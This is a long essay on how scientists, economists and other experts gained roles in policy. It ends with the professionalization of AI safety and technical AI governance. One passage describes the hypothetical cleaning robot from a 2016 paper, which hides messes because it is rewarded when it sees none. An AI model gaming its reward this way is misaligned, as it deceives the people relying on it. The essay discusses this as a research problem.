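The timing suggests that repression mattered more than funding. Scientists began speaking out again in the late 1950s as repression eased, even though military money was still plentiful and their disciplines had become larger and more specialized. In 1958 the chemist Linus Pauling released a petition for a ban on nuclear tests, and *Nuclear Protest Movements* counts 2,875 Americans among the petition's 11,000 signatories. The comparison isn't perfect, because fallout had given scientists a new reason to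 speak, but the revival is hard to explain if research contracts alone had kept them quiet.

Professionalization therefore played a fairly small part in scientists' silence in the early 1950s. It better explains why so few scientists volunteered for political work in ordinary times, when nothing seemed urgent enough to put research aside. It may also explain why scientists who returned to politics organized outside their disciplines. In the 1950s, fear of investigation also influenced this choice, because it encouraged scientists to describe their work as apolitical. The late 1960s provide clearer evidence, because scientists then had less to fear from loyalty committees but still set up separate organizations.

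### Information without recommendations in St. Louis

Scientists at Washington University and members of local religious, women's and labour groups founded the Greater St. Louis Citizens' Committee for Nuclear Information (CNI) in 1958. Many of the founders came from the movement to ban the bomb, but the scientists persuaded the others that the committee should explain the health effects of fallout and let the public decide about nuclear testing.

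Moore gives several reasons for this choice. Taking a position was still risky, and earlier attempts to get colleagues to agree on one had failed. Scientists disagreed about how harmful fallout was. The founders also believed that citizens needed facts that neither the government nor partisan scientists had slanted.

The biologist Barry Commoner turned this belief into a theory of scientists' role in politics. The historian Michael Egan writes in Policy Options that Commoner thought scientists should measure a hazard, but everyone should help decide how much of it to accept. A biologist could estimate how many illnesses fallout might cause, but had no special authority to say whether a new bomb was worth them.

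CNI kept practising scientists involved because it needed them to interpret the research and explain it in ordinary language. They shared the organizing with local citizens, so no separate staff of experts stood between the scientists and their audience. But the committee was less neutral than its rule suggests. People who campaign against the bomb and then choose to publicize the dangers of fallout have made a political choice, even if every fact they publish is correct.

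CNI's contribution to the 1963 treaty banning above-ground nuclear tests is hard to judge, because the petitioners and a large protest movement also wanted a ban. Its method had a clearer influence, because Commoner and others founded the Scientists' Institute for Public Information that year to spread it nationally.

In 1965 Commoner took the idea back into research by applying for federal money for a centre at Washington University that would study environmental hazards across disciplines and share its results with newspapers and local groups. The government had hoped to support ten such centres but funded only his. In 1966 the funding passed to an agency that organized its research by traditional disciplines, and reviewers cut the centre's budget every year. Commoner had to seek money elsewhere, including from the Rockefeller Foundation and the Shah of Iran. Scientists who tried to combine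 public and technical work could therefore face disciplinary barriers inside the university as well as in their professional societies.

### Experts against the Atomic Energy Commission

The Union of Concerned Scientists (UCS) grew out of protests at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) in 1969, when student activists challenged scientists to take a public position on the misuse of technology. Student activism soon died down, but a small group of scientists kept working. *Challenging the Atomic Energy Commission on Nuclear Reactor Safety*, another chapter of Primack and von Hippel's book, describes their best-known early campaign.

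The campaign began with Dan Ford, a non-scientist with an economics degree from Harvard who was studying the costs of electricity. In the spring of 1971 he noticed an official announcement that the public had thirty days to request a hearing on a new nuclear power station at Plymouth, Massachusetts. He took the matter to UCS, whose members invited him to organize their case. They filed the petition a few hours before the deadline.

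UCS then learned that tests of a small model reactor in Idaho had gone badly. If a pipe breaks and a reactor loses its cooling water, an emergency system must flood the core within about a minute to keep it from melting. In the tests, escaping steam swept the emergency water out through the same break. The model was too crude to show that real reactors would fail, but the AEC had relied on computer programs to show that reactors were safe, and those programs had not predicted this.

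Two national television news programmes covered the Union of Concerned Scientists' July 1971 report on the evening it came out. The group still knew little about reactors. The physicist Henry Kendall, later its chief reactor expert, admitted that he had been unsure of the basic differences between the two main commercial designs. But he and his colleagues understood the physics, and they only had to find a serious weakness in the Atomic Energy Commission's case, not master everything its engineers knew.

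They found one in the assumption that the core would keep its shape during an accident. Experiments at the government's Oak Ridge laboratory had shown fuel rods swelling and rupturing at temperatures hundreds of degrees below those the AEC allowed. When Ford, Kendall and the physicist James MacKenzie visited Oak Ridge in November 1971, they were surprised that its scientists largely shared their doubts. By the following summer Ford was testifying at AEC hearings on reactor safety.

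The work depended on people who could give it a great deal of time. MacKenzie had left MIT for a full-time environmental job at the Massachusetts Audubon Society. Ian Forbes, the group's only nuclear engineer, had to drop out before the most technical part because he was returning to full-time teaching. The same competition for time limits policy work in universities.

UCS turned an internal technical problem into a national controversy. It was also effective in Massachusetts, where the governor eventually replaced several senior officials after MacKenzie and his colleagues published a critical report on the state health department. Unlike CNI, UCS openly argued for particular decisions, but it still relied on scientific evidence and expert authority. It has also lasted, and EDGE Funders describes it as an alliance of more than 200,000 citizens and scientists, though that figure doesn't separate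 researchers from other members.

### Science for the People

Some scientists thought both approaches gave science too much credit. The group that became known as Science for the People formed in 1968–1969, and many members were active in the movement against the Vietnam War. They argued that governments and companies had already put research to political use, whatever individual researchers intended. An article in Bunk quotes their view that discovery and application could "no longer be distinguished from each other".

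If that is right, a professional society that claims to be neutral is taking a side, because it helps make military research respectable. Members of Science for the People therefore brought their politics to the societies' meetings. They demanded that speakers discuss the political implications of their work, staged political theatre and refused awards. Local chapters also did practical work, such as sending books and instruments to scientists in Vietnam and helping Central American farmers design new ways of growing crops.

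Scientists and students did this work themselves in a decentralized organization without a formal hierarchy, so it had no professional leaders who could drift away from its members. They hoped to end the division between a scientist's job and her politics. But they still needed their own organization because the societies wouldn't adopt their programme, which fits Moore's account.

These organizations' achievements are hard to measure by the laws passed. Moore argues that scientists' public disputes between 1945 and 1975 helped weaken their authority to make unchallenged claims, while scientific evidence became more important in political debate. She also points to other causes, including the thalidomide disaster and the growth of government regulation. With separate organizations, a scientific society could avoid taking sides on a missile, but the public could still see that scientists disagreed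 about it.

Scientific meetings were also an awkward target for protest, because a protest could embarrass a weapons adviser but not remove him from his committee. Haraway (1975), in *The Transformation of the Left in Science*, observes that general scientific associations represent scientists to the public but hold little power in the modern state, where the system of scientific advisers matters more.

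### Full-time staff and working scientists

Primack and von Hippel thought that volunteers usually arrived too late. In most of their cases, independent scientists acted only after years of official misconduct, because only a crisis made them put their research aside. Organizations with paid staff could watch an agency between crises. They could also give an outsider some standing. In their book's closing chapter, Primack and von Hippel argue that if an official can borrow authority from his agency, his critic should be able to borrow it from a university, a scientific society or a public interest group.

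The Federation of American Scientists (FAS) shows how much difference one full-time person could make. By 1969 it had a budget of about $7,000 and a mostly volunteer staff, and by 1970 only two of its roughly thirty local chapters from the 1950s were left. That year Jeremy Stone gave up a promising academic career to run it, and for five years he was the only employee. He helped persuade the Armed Services Committees of both houses of Congress to hear witnesses against the administration's weapons plans. In 1971 witnesses from the federation helped convince a powerful committee chairman to refuse an expansion of the antiballistic missile system. By 1973 the federation had about 6,000 members.

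Stone's success depended partly on scientists who kept their day jobs. Several former government advisers had joined the FAS in the late 1960s after losing arguments inside the administration. Herbert York, once the Pentagon's head of research, and the physicist Marvin Goldberger each served as its unpaid chairman. Stone had time to organize hearings, and scientists like these had the knowledge and reputation to persuade senators. They divided the work, but at this stage there was no obvious separation between them within the FAS.

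Stone dissolved the chapter system in 1970, so the FAS no longer had local branches where an ordinary physicist might meet other members. By the mid-1980s, Briggle reports, it relied more on journalists, policy analysts and other professional staff than on famous scientists. Its 2004 budget was $3 million, mostly from foundations, with smaller shares from government grants and membership dues. Dues brought in $125,000, or about 4%. Briggle gives its membership as just over 2,000, a third of the 1973 figure. An organization funded this way can survive if scientists lose interest, but it also has less financial reason to notice that they have.

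The reactor campaign shows what an organization could lose if its staff stopped working with scientists, though budgets and membership counts can't show whether that happened. UCS learned how widely its doubts were shared because its members could talk physics with the people at Oak Ridge, who gave them useful documents. A policy analyst with no contacts in a laboratory might never have known whom to ask.

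Primack and von Hippel thought the scientific community had made a mistake by leaving its public responsibilities mostly to official government advisers, since responsibility "can only be shared". A physicist makes much the same mistake if she pays her dues to the Federation of American Scientists (FAS) and assumes that its staff will deal with nuclear weapons.

The first full-time campaigners had come from research. MacKenzie was a nuclear physicist before he joined the Audubon Society, and he still had colleagues in the field. But a separate career in political work was already forming. In 1971 the Environmental Defense Fund began hiring young scientists, including an engineer who had worked with MacKenzie and UCS as a student, to work alongside its lawyers. People who enter political work this early gain years of practice that an occasional volunteer can't match, but they have less time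 to build a reputation among researchers or make friends in a laboratory.

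## When professional standing gives researchers a role in policy

In February 1946, while the atomic scientists were still lobbying Congress, the Employment Act gave American economists a permanent role advising the president. The act committed the federal government to promoting employment and created the Council of Economic Advisers. The president appoints its three members, who must each be "exceptionally qualified" by training and experience to analyse the economy. Economists had earlier lost university posts for speaking about railroads and silver, but their profession now had a role established by law, as the standing account would predict.

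### Economists inside government

Economists in official posts still disagreed about whether to advise or advocate. Edwin Nourse, the first chair of the US Council of Economic Advisers, wanted to give the president private, non-partisan advice and refused to testify before Congress. His colleague Leon Keyserling, a lawyer who had studied economics without finishing a doctorate, defended President Truman's programme in public. Nourse resigned in 1949 and Keyserling succeeded him. Academic credentials had helped economists get the council created, but a president could still prefer a political ally as an adviser.

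Other posts carry more power. Central bankers set interest rates as well as advising on them, and some come straight from universities. Ben Bernanke left Princeton's economics department for the Federal Reserve Board in 2002 and became its chair in 2006.

*Do Economists Make Policies?* (2014; shorter version on OUPblog, 2015), by the sociologists Daniel Hirschman and Elizabeth Popp Berman, examines how far economists shape policy. It distinguishes the authority of the profession, the positions economists hold inside institutions, and the influence of economics on how policymakers frame problems.

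Professional authority alone often fails to change policy. In 1930 more than a thousand American economists asked President Hoover to veto a bill that steeply raised tariffs, but he signed it. In 1981, 364 British economists attacked the Thatcher government's policy in a letter to *The Times*, but the government kept to it. Economists had much more influence in 1993, when Congress told the Federal Communications Commission to auction radio frequencies. The commission had to design an unfamiliar kind of auction quickly, and game theorists could explain how different rules would affect the bidding. It adopted a format close to one that Paul Milgrom and Robert Wilson had proposed, even though both were working for a telephone company that planned to bid.

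Economists who work inside an institution can have a say in policy even when nobody has asked the profession for its opinion. Staff at the Congressional Budget Office, which Congress created in 1974, estimate what bills would cost. A senator who dislikes an estimate usually still has to deal with it before a vote.

Economists can also influence decisions they take no part in, when officials are required to use economic reasoning. The Clean Air Act of 1970 required regulators to limit common pollutants to levels that protect health, without weighing the cost. In 1981 President Reagan ordered agencies to compare costs and benefits before issuing major rules, as far as the law allowed. Suppose a safety rule would cost $600 million a year and prevent 50 deaths. An official applying a health standard would ask whether people are safe, but under Reagan's order even a lawyer who has never studied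 economics has to ask whether preventing a death is worth $12 million.

Berman calls this the economic style of reasoning. In the Niskanen Center interview *Did Economists Move Democrats to the Right*, she describes it as closer to introductory economics than to the work of economists with doctorates. She argues that it shaped which policies officials considered and became a constraint, particularly for Democrats.

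Politicians' wishes explain part of this success. The LPE Project's *When It Comes to the History of Economics*, a sharply critical essay on policy economists, claims they meet a demand for "channeling the inclinations of those in power". But demand can't explain everything if the style later constrained the politicians who had adopted it. In 1965 President Johnson, a Democrat, extended a budgeting system based on this kind of analysis from the Pentagon to civilian agencies. According to Berman, later Democrats found it harder to justify programmes in terms of rights or equality because officials had learned to ask about efficiency.

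### How economists gained standing in three countries

Economists reached government by different routes in different countries. The sociologist Marion Fourcade compares the United States, Britain and France from the 1890s to the 1990s in *Economists and Societies* (2009). American economists built large doctoral programmes and sold their skills to agencies, companies and courts. In Britain, a small circle around Cambridge, Oxford and London had close ties to ministers and senior officials, and formal credentials mattered less. Keynes, its most influential member, had a degree in mathematics. In France, engineers from elite state schools did much of the government's economic work, while universities taught economics mainly in law faculties until the late 1950s.

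Van den Berg (2010), in a review also titled *Economists and Societies*, places Fourcade's book among critiques of the "universalizing discourse" of economics, the idea that the discipline is the same everywhere. Survey figures from the book support the criticism. According to Marginal Revolution's *Economists and Societies* (2009), only 49% of French economists around 1981 thought flexible exchange rates were effective, compared with 94% in the United States and 92% in West Germany. Fifty-two percent of French economists thought rent control reduced the quantity and quality of housing.

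A French minister who asked two economists about exchange rates could easily have received opposite answers. Yet economics had an established place in the French state because state engineers already held administrative posts and used economics in their work. Agreement among economists may make their advice harder to dismiss, but the French case shows that a government can employ economists without it.

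Official posts also involve few economists, despite the prestige of economics. The Council of Economic Advisers has three members and a small staff, and thousands of American economists never work for it. Its influence is therefore consistent with a division of labour, in which a few economists advise government and most do not, as well as with the view that professional standing gives economists a role in policy. The council reduces the risk that advisers and academics lose touch by borrowing many of its senior economists from universities for a year or two. They return to their departments knowing what officials ask for and which findings officials can use.

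### Epistemic communities

Shared beliefs matter much more in the theory of epistemic communities, which explains how experts can lead governments to cooperate. The standard definition comes from the political scientist Peter Haas (1992), in his *Introduction* to a special issue of the journal *International Organization*. An epistemic community is "a network of professionals with recognized expertise and competence in a particular domain" and a claim to knowledge that policymakers need. Its members may come from several disciplines, but they share four things:

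- values that give them a reason to act;
- beliefs about what causes the problem;
- standards for judging evidence;
- a common policy project.

Haas's expert communities share both a policy aim and a way of testing evidence, which excludes many groups that people casually call expert communities. Chemists who agree about a reaction but have no policy aim don't qualify, and neither do campaigners who share only an aim. Haas thinks such communities gain influence when a problem is too uncertain for leaders to know where their interests lie. Officials then ask experts what causes the problem and what different policies would do. If some of these experts take posts in ministries and international bodies, their views can keep shaping policy after the crisis has passed.

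As governments grew, they created more openings for experts. Haas reports that about 70 independent countries had 850 ministries in 1950, an average of 12 each, while 140 countries had 2,500 in 1975, or nearly 18 each. The US federal government employed 123,927 scientific and technical staff in 1954 and 238,041 in 1983. Ministers rarely had similar training. Only 9.5% of those who served between 1945 and 1981 counted as specialists, mostly engineers and agronomists.

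Other researchers have used Haas's term more loosely than he did. Dunlop (2011), in *Epistemic Communities*, found 638 works that cited Haas's introduction, but few checked whether a group held all four kinds of belief. Most used the term for any group of experts giving advice. Cross (2013), in *Re-thinking Epistemic Communities Twenty Years Later*, adds that most of the research deals only with scientists, though the concept also covers other professionals. The size of the literature is therefore weak evidence for the theory.

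### The ozone layer

The best-known epistemic community worked to protect the ozone layer, which shields the Earth from ultraviolet radiation. In 1974 Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland, chemists at the University of California, Irvine, proposed that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), used in spray cans and refrigerators, could destroy ozone high in the atmosphere. *The role of expertise in governance processes*, by the sociologist Reiner Grundmann, describes how DuPont, the largest producer, responded with a full-page newspaper advertisement in which it promised to stop production if reputable evidence showed that CFCs caused a health hazard, and argued that no such evidence existed.

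The United States acted long before the science was settled. The Clean Air Act of 1977 provided for a ban on non-essential uses of CFCs, such as spray cans, based on "a reasonable expectation" of harm rather than conclusive proof. Regulators had a hypothesis and computer models but no measurements showing that the ozone layer had changed. In 1985 scientists reported severe ozone losses over Antarctica that no model had predicted. It took them more than two years to explain the losses, and by then governments had signed the Montreal Protocol of 1987, which limited CFCs internationally.

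Haas's own study of the case, *Banning chlorofluorocarbons* (1992), draws on more than 35 interviews. He concludes that a transnational community of atmospheric scientists and concerned policymakers influenced how soon and how strictly governments regulated CFCs. He says its members persuaded individuals and captured "various decision-making channels". Most importantly, they influenced the US government and DuPont, and this changed the situation other countries and companies faced.

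One difficulty is deciding who belonged to the community. UCLouvain's *The epistemic community for the protection of the ozone layer* lists the members according to Haas. They include the scientists Rowland and Molina, but also John Negroponte and Richard Benedick of the State Department, who worked on the American negotiating position. If negotiators count as members, we would expect the community to influence the negotiations. A stronger test would start with the scientists alone and trace how they persuaded Benedick.

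Grundmann gives more credit to scientists who campaigned. Rowland lectured widely and told Congress that possible environmental harm should far outweigh economic disruption. James Lovelock, an early opponent of regulation, complained that Rowland "barnstormed" from town to town and thought this was no way to do science. But Lovelock also said that the public and politicians would probably never have taken the problem seriously otherwise, and that Rowland was probably right to do it because he believed in it. On this view, Rowland's standing helped him, but he also had to act as an advocate, and some people thought he had betrayed scientific ideals.

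### Do experts prevail only when governments want their advice?

Critics object that governments listen to experts mainly when the experts support what the government already wants. Haas acknowledges that earlier studies found that scientists had only a slight and short-lived influence on American policy, and that, according to political theories, leaders defer to experts only for help with existing goals. He replies that leaders may not know which course serves their interests, and that they may leave a decision to experts during a crisis and then find it hard to take back.

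Economists are one of the harder cases for Haas. The same journal issue included G. John Ikenberry's study of British and American economists who helped plan the post-war economic order. Haas summarizes it as showing that experts could agree only in areas removed from the political turmoil. Dunlop's work on growth hormones in farming supports the same objection. The European Union and the United States each used their own experts, who interpreted the same evidence differently, to justify opposite policies.

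Scientists must have helped to create the demand for action on ozone, because few politicians were looking for a reason to ban spray cans in 1974. But political conditions affected how much the scientists achieved in each country. According to a note in *Banning chlorofluorocarbons*, a small committee of European environment ministers could support stricter controls when Britain wasn't a member, though Britain could still block them in the full committee. In *More Problems With the FJC Science Manual for Federal Judges*, Pielke rejects a standard account in which scientific findings led to agreement on ozone policy.

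Governments set up the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change in 1988, partly to replace competing assessments with a single authoritative one. This gave climate scientists an official channel that Rowland had lacked. Yet Grundmann, writing before the 2015 Paris Agreement, judged such bodies "remarkably ineffective" politically. The comparison shows that a strong scientific consensus and a formal advisory role aren't enough when a policy is expensive. It doesn't show that campaigners are generally more effective than panels, because cutting carbon emissions also costs much more than changing the propellant in a spray can.

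Haas's contributors tried to separate the effect of expertise from that of politics by comparing countries with and without active experts, and the same country over time. These comparisons help, but governments that care about a problem probably also fund more experts on it. The most convincing evidence would come from cases where experts changed what officials wanted. The American spray-can ban is closer to this than the Montreal negotiations, because many officials already supported controls by the time of the negotiations.

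### Software experts and missile defence

In March 1983 President Reagan called for a defence against nuclear missiles, and the resulting Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI) planned to use computers to coordinate satellites, radars and weapons. The programme invited David Parnas, a software engineer who had long advised the Navy, to join a panel on computing. He resigned in June 1985 and sent eight short essays explaining why nobody could trust the software.

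Parnas's objection began with the difference between software and more familiar machines, and did not extend to military work in general. If a bridge holds ten tonnes and twenty tonnes, an engineer can be fairly sure it will hold fifteen, because small changes in load usually have small effects. A program can work with one input and fail with another that is almost identical. If its behaviour depends on 100 independent yes-or-no conditions, there are 2¹⁰⁰ possible combinations, or about 1.3 × 10³⁰. Testing them all at a billion a second would take about 40 trillion years.

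Programmers usually release software, watch it fail and then repair it. The missile-defence software would first run under realistic conditions in a nuclear war, against an enemy trying to deceive it, and nobody would have time to fix it. Parnas concluded that even if the system happened to work, the United States could never trust it enough to rely on it.

Other panel members accepted that a tightly centralized system would be too complex, but argued that a loose network of battle stations would be easier to test and could survive some failures. Parnas thought this underestimated how much the stations would have to coordinate. Like the physicists of 1969, computer scientists who wanted to campaign had formed their own organization, Computer Professionals for Social Responsibility. Researchers in Palo Alto had started it in 1981 out of concern about nuclear war, and it helped organize a public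 debate at MIT in October 1985.

The historian Rebecca Slayton explains in *Arguments that Count* (2013) why physicists carried more weight than software experts in disputes over missile defence. Physicists could calculate how much energy a laser would need to destroy a missile, and supporters of missile defence had to accept the calculation or find a mistake in it. A 1987 study for the American Physical Society concluded that laser and particle-beam weapons needed at least another decade of research before anyone could judge whether they would work. Software experts had no comparable method for showing that a program was too complex to trust. They could describe projects that had gone wrong, but supporters could reply that better tools or managers would have prevented the failures.

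Slayton's explanation is persuasive, though physicists also had other advantages. They had built the atomic bomb and had advised governments on weapons for forty years, whereas the term "software engineering" dated only from the late 1960s. Comparing Parnas with a physicist therefore can't isolate the effect of their methods. Policymakers did eventually listen to software experts. In 1988 Congress's Office of Technology Assessment warned of a significant probability that the software would fail catastrophically the first time the system was used in war.

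SDI continued anyway. The administration wanted advice on how to build the system, but Parnas said nobody could build one worth trusting. Physicists with better calculations didn't stop the programme either. An accepted method can make an expert's objection harder to dismiss, but a government that doesn't want to hear the objection can still ignore it.

### Asilomar and the rules for recombinant DNA

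Molecular biologists had far more control over the rules for their own research. By the early 1970s they could join DNA from different species and grow it in bacteria. Some of them worried that a bacterium carrying, say, genes from a tumour virus might escape and infect people. In July 1974 a group led by Paul Berg of Stanford asked colleagues to voluntarily pause certain experiments until scientists understood the risks better.

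About 150 people, mostly scientists, met at Asilomar, California, in February 1975 to decide how to resume recombinant DNA experiments. They agreed to match precautions to the estimated danger of each experiment. For riskier work, researchers would use more secure laboratories and weakened bacteria that could hardly survive outside them. Lawyers warned them that they might be liable if someone was harmed, which probably made agreement easier.

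The National Institutes of Health (NIH), which funded much of the research, turned this approach into official guidelines in June 1976. The guidelines defined four levels of laboratory containment, from ordinary good practice to sealed facilities, and banned a few kinds of experiment. A laboratory that broke the rules could lose its grants, but they didn't bind companies that used their own money.

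These scientists hardly fit Andrew Abbott's theory that professionals gain respect by avoiding public problems. Berg's co-organizers included the leading biologists Sydney Brenner and David Baltimore, who won a Nobel Prize later that year. The policy problem also kept them close to their technical work, because a committee deciding how to contain a bacterium needs to know how it survives and exchanges genes. The researchers best qualified to do the experiments could therefore also claim to be best qualified to regulate them.

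The organizers set aside biological weapons and the ethics of altering human genes to concentrate on laboratory safety, a question that biologists could answer. This was a reasonable way to reach agreement in under four days, but the early federal rules kept much the same focus. The historian Susan Wright argues in *Molecular Politics* (1994) that scientists' narrow definition of the problem helped them keep control of the field. Senator Edward Kennedy similarly objected in 1975 that scientists alone had imposed the pause and then lifted it.

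In 1976 the city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, considered whether residents should accept a new laboratory at Harvard. It halted the riskier experiments and appointed a board of local citizens to study them. After months of hearings, the board recommended allowing the research with some extra precautions. Its conclusion was close to the scientists' own, which suggests that they had little to fear from including the public. The case also shows that citizens could learn enough to take part.

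In 1977, Congress considered several bills to regulate recombinant DNA research. Many biologists lobbied against strict controls, and none of the bills passed. NIH relaxed its guidelines over the following years as the feared accidents did not occur. Biologists' professional standing had given them a large role in policy, which they used partly to limit the role of others.

### When standing leads to policy work

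These cases suggest that professional standing gives researchers a role in policy when government has posts for them, when their methods can answer officials' questions, and when officials want the answers.

| | Official posts | Method for the official question | Demand from government |
|---|---|---|---|
| American economists after 1946 | Permanent council, central bank, later budget offices | Estimates of costs, prices and employment | Lasting, though presidents often ignored particular advice |
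| Ozone scientists | Allies in several agencies | Models, then measurements after 1985 | Enough for a spray-can ban in 1977, much stronger after 1985 |
| Software experts on SDI | Temporary panel | No accepted test of when software is too complex to trust | For help building the system, much less for objections |
| Molecular biologists | Committees at NIH | Levels of containment matched to estimated risk | Strong from NIH, which needed safety rules |

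Demand seems to be the hardest condition to do without. Parnas had an official appointment and a careful argument, but he couldn't make the administration reconsider the purpose of SDI. Rowland began with little demand and helped create it through years of public campaigning that many of his colleagues would have avoided.

Official posts matter most when demand for researchers' advice weakens. A president may lose interest in economists, but the Council of Economic Advisers still has members and a staff whose job is to advise him. Scientists whose role in policy depends on a crisis can return to their laboratories when it ends. Governments later applied the same principle in creating AI institutes with permanent technical staff.

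A less obvious drawback of a suitable method is that it gives researchers a reason to concentrate on the questions they can answer, and officials may then forget the others. A cost-benefit analysis can show that a factory's total benefits exceed its harm without showing whether the people who breathe its smoke receive any of the benefits. At Asilomar, biologists could estimate how likely a bacterium was to escape, but those estimates could not settle who should decide how to use the new technique.

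## How AI safety became a profession with technical and policy careers

AI safety began with a few philosophers and forum writers, and most of its paid jobs date from after 2015. Eliezer Yudkowsky founded the organization now called the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in 2000 to speed up the development of AI, but it began to focus on AI's risks around 2005. The philosopher Nick Bostrom opened the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford in 2005. Both groups asked what might happen if machines became far more intelligent than people. MIRI later worked mainly on the mathematics of how an ideally rational agent would reason, because no AI system was capable enough for useful experiments.

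Most computer scientists ignored the people working on AI safety. According to Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity*, academics regarded the subject as "very fringe" until quite recently. The interpretability researcher Naomi Saphra compares their suspicion to how people feel about someone "trying to recruit you to their religion". Victoria Krakovna of Google DeepMind helped found the Future of Life Institute, whose conference in Puerto Rico in January 2015 brought AI safety and machine learning researchers together. In the panel discussion *Current Issues in AI Safety* (2024), she recalls that it took a lot of work just to get the two communities to talk to each other.

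*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016), by researchers at Google, OpenAI, Stanford and Berkeley, gave researchers shared problems to work on. Its main example is a cleaning robot. The robot might knock over a vase because going around it takes longer, or hide a mess because it is rewarded when it sees no mess. It might try a wet mop on an electrical socket, or use habits that were safe in an office on a factory floor, where they are dangerous. Its owner might be too busy to check every room. Doctoral students could simulate problems like these, measure how often the robot failed and publish the results, regardless of their views on superintelligence.

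AI safety had become a possible career for people trained in machine learning. The field's turn to experiments resembles the change in American quantum mechanics courses after World War II, when calculation displaced discussion of what the theory meant. But physics teachers were coping with crowded classes, while AI safety was still a tiny field when its researchers turned to experiments.

### Who created the posts

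Companies provided many of the technical jobs. DeepMind and OpenAI employed safety researchers early on, and former OpenAI staff founded Anthropic in 2021. Such jobs can disappear quickly. In July 2023 OpenAI announced a Superalignment team and promised it a fifth of the computing power the company had secured by then, but it disbanded the team in May 2024.

The main early donor was Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving. It gave OpenAI $30 million in 2017 and committed $55 million in 2019 to a new policy research centre at Georgetown University in Washington. Donors were paying for AI policy specialists while the technical field was still small, so these specialists can't simply have taken over work that technical researchers had abandoned.

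Few of these posts offered the protection that the American Association of University Professors had called for in 1915. In 2022 the FTX Future Fund, a charity financed by the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, gave $18.7 million in named AI safety grants in about half a year. The exchange collapsed that November, and some recipients had to return money.

Governments became major employers in 2023, when Britain and the United States announced AI safety institutes. In 2025 the British institute became the AI Security Institute, and the American one became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation.

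A database of 323 events in the field's history, from 2005 to June 2026, gives a rough picture of how the field changed. Philosophical and strategic work accounts for six of the nine events up to 2013 (67%) and 6% of those since 2024, while technical safety has risen to about 60%. Researchers' share fell from 56% to 29%, as companies reached 26% and governments 24%. The early percentages rest on only nine events, and the database comes with a warning that event counts partly reflect how much was collected, with much more detail for recent years.

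In the same database, grants for governance work rose from $0.4 million in 2018 to $18.4 million in 2023, when technical safety received $24.6 million. These figures understate the gap between the two fields because they leave out company salaries. Interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model, received about $1 million in itemized grants over the whole period, but researchers posted more than 600 papers on it in 2025.

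### What technical careers reward

A technical researcher has to show she can run experiments. Conference papers help, especially if she wants a university post, and companies usually also test whether she can write and debug machine learning code. Many people enter through MATS (ML Alignment & Theory Scholars), a training programme that pairs early-career researchers with experienced mentors. Its applications rose about twentyfold in three years, according to Transformer, and its admission rate is now nearly as low as Harvard's. An applicant who spends a month writing a memo for a ministry has less time to produce the experiments that mentors look for.

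Access to models is another reward. Training a leading model in 2025 took more than 100,000 specialized processors, far beyond any university's budget. David Krueger, a professor at the University of Montreal, says many researchers feel they must join a company to work on the best systems, although some company employees report having little more access than academics. A computer science doctoral stipend is also about a fifth of the median technical salary at OpenAI.

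AI safety has been slower to adopt peer review. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the non-profit Apollo Research, says that even the fastest conferences take about three months, which at the frontier is "like three years in the rest of the world". Many researchers post papers online without waiting for review, or publish on the forum LessWrong and its offshoot, the AI Alignment Forum. To join the Alignment Forum, a writer has to earn "significant trust" from existing members, and a job in the field is not enough. Researchers still judge one another's work, but mostly within the same small community. Specialists in language processing complain that newcomers to interpretability ignore mainstream conferences and reinvent existing methods.

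Transformer's main funder, Coefficient Giving, also funds much of the work the article criticizes, so the criticism is hard to dismiss as outside hostility.

In *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research*, Navaie (2026) reports a pilot study of ten alignment papers. None cited an independent replication, an outside audit or an external attempt to break its main claim, though nine discussed their limitations. Navaie coded the papers alone, and with so few of them the true rate of independent verification could be as high as 28%. He also had no comparison group of ordinary machine learning papers, which may be no better. He proposes a code of eight principles for the field, including independent verification, arguing that a researcher who claims a system won't cause a catastrophe needs stronger evidence than one who claims it scores well on average.

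### What policy careers reward

An AI policy specialist usually needs training in law, economics or political science, or experience in government. Legislators and their staff want someone who can explain a bill in two pages by the afternoon and knows which committee will consider it, and a conference paper is little evidence of either ability.

Fellowships help people get policy experience. In Washington, the Horizon Institute for Public Service trains people with expertise in AI and other emerging technologies and places them in federal agencies, congressional offices and think tanks. The Talos Network runs a similar programme in Brussels, where fellows train in European policy before their placements. A placement lets a technical researcher learn how government works, but it also means a long break from publishing experiments.

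Critics worry about who pays for these posts. In *Resisting AI and the Consolidation of Power* (Hendrix, 2024), a podcast interview, the social scientist Jacob Metcalf claims that non-profits linked to effective altruism spend $10 million a year on congressional fellowships, though he gives no source for the figure. Effective altruism is a movement that tries to find the most effective ways of doing good, and many of its members regard AI as a leading threat to humanity. If a fellow costs $150,000 a year, $10 million would pay for about 67 fellows, which is a lot for a legislature with few technical specialists. Metcalf fears that the fellows crowd out other views of AI.

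People who do similar work outside AI safety want it to become more of a profession. These "public interest technologists" use technical skills for civil rights groups, charities and other organizations that serve the public. For *Shaping a Profession, Building a Community* (2025), Knodel, Balakrishnan and Chambers interviewed 11 senior practitioners in 2021 and discussed the results with 20 in 2023. The participants wanted a clearer career path and more recognition. One said there was still no good model for doing this work as a lifelong career, and asked, "What do you study? Where do you go after?" Another found it easier to speak for an organization than as a lone "crazy privacy advocate".

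The interviewees' requests support the idea that professional standing can bring technical people into policy. They also feared professionalizing in the wrong way, and several said that organizations put technologists in a separate team, where they answer technical questions but have little say in decisions. The Center for Democracy and Technology, where Knodel and colleagues worked, had this problem and moved its technologists into teams organized around policy issues. The researchers interviewed only people who had succeeded in the field, so those who gave up might have named other obstacles, such as pay.

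### Technical AI governance

Some researchers do technical work designed for regulators. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (Reuel, Bucknall et al., 2024) defines technical AI governance as technical analysis and tools for supporting the effective governance of AI. This work can show where a rule is needed, help officials compare options, or make a rule enforceable. It doesn't include research meant to make AI systems safer.

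One open problem is how to verify what data a company used to train a model. Suppose a law bans training on stolen medical records. A company hands over a dataset, and an inspector confirms that it contains none. The company may have trained the model on something else, so the inspector also needs evidence that this dataset produced the model.

Researchers have proposed a method that works roughly as follows.

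1. The company saves copies of the model throughout training and records which data it used between each copy and the next.
2. It fixes the random choices in the training process in advance, so that it can't adjust them later to fit a false record.
3. The inspector picks some stretches of training, repeats them with the recorded data and checks that the result closely matches the next saved copy.
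4. The inspector also tests how well each copy predicts the data the company says it has just used. Models temporarily do better on data they have recently seen, so a poor result suggests a false record.

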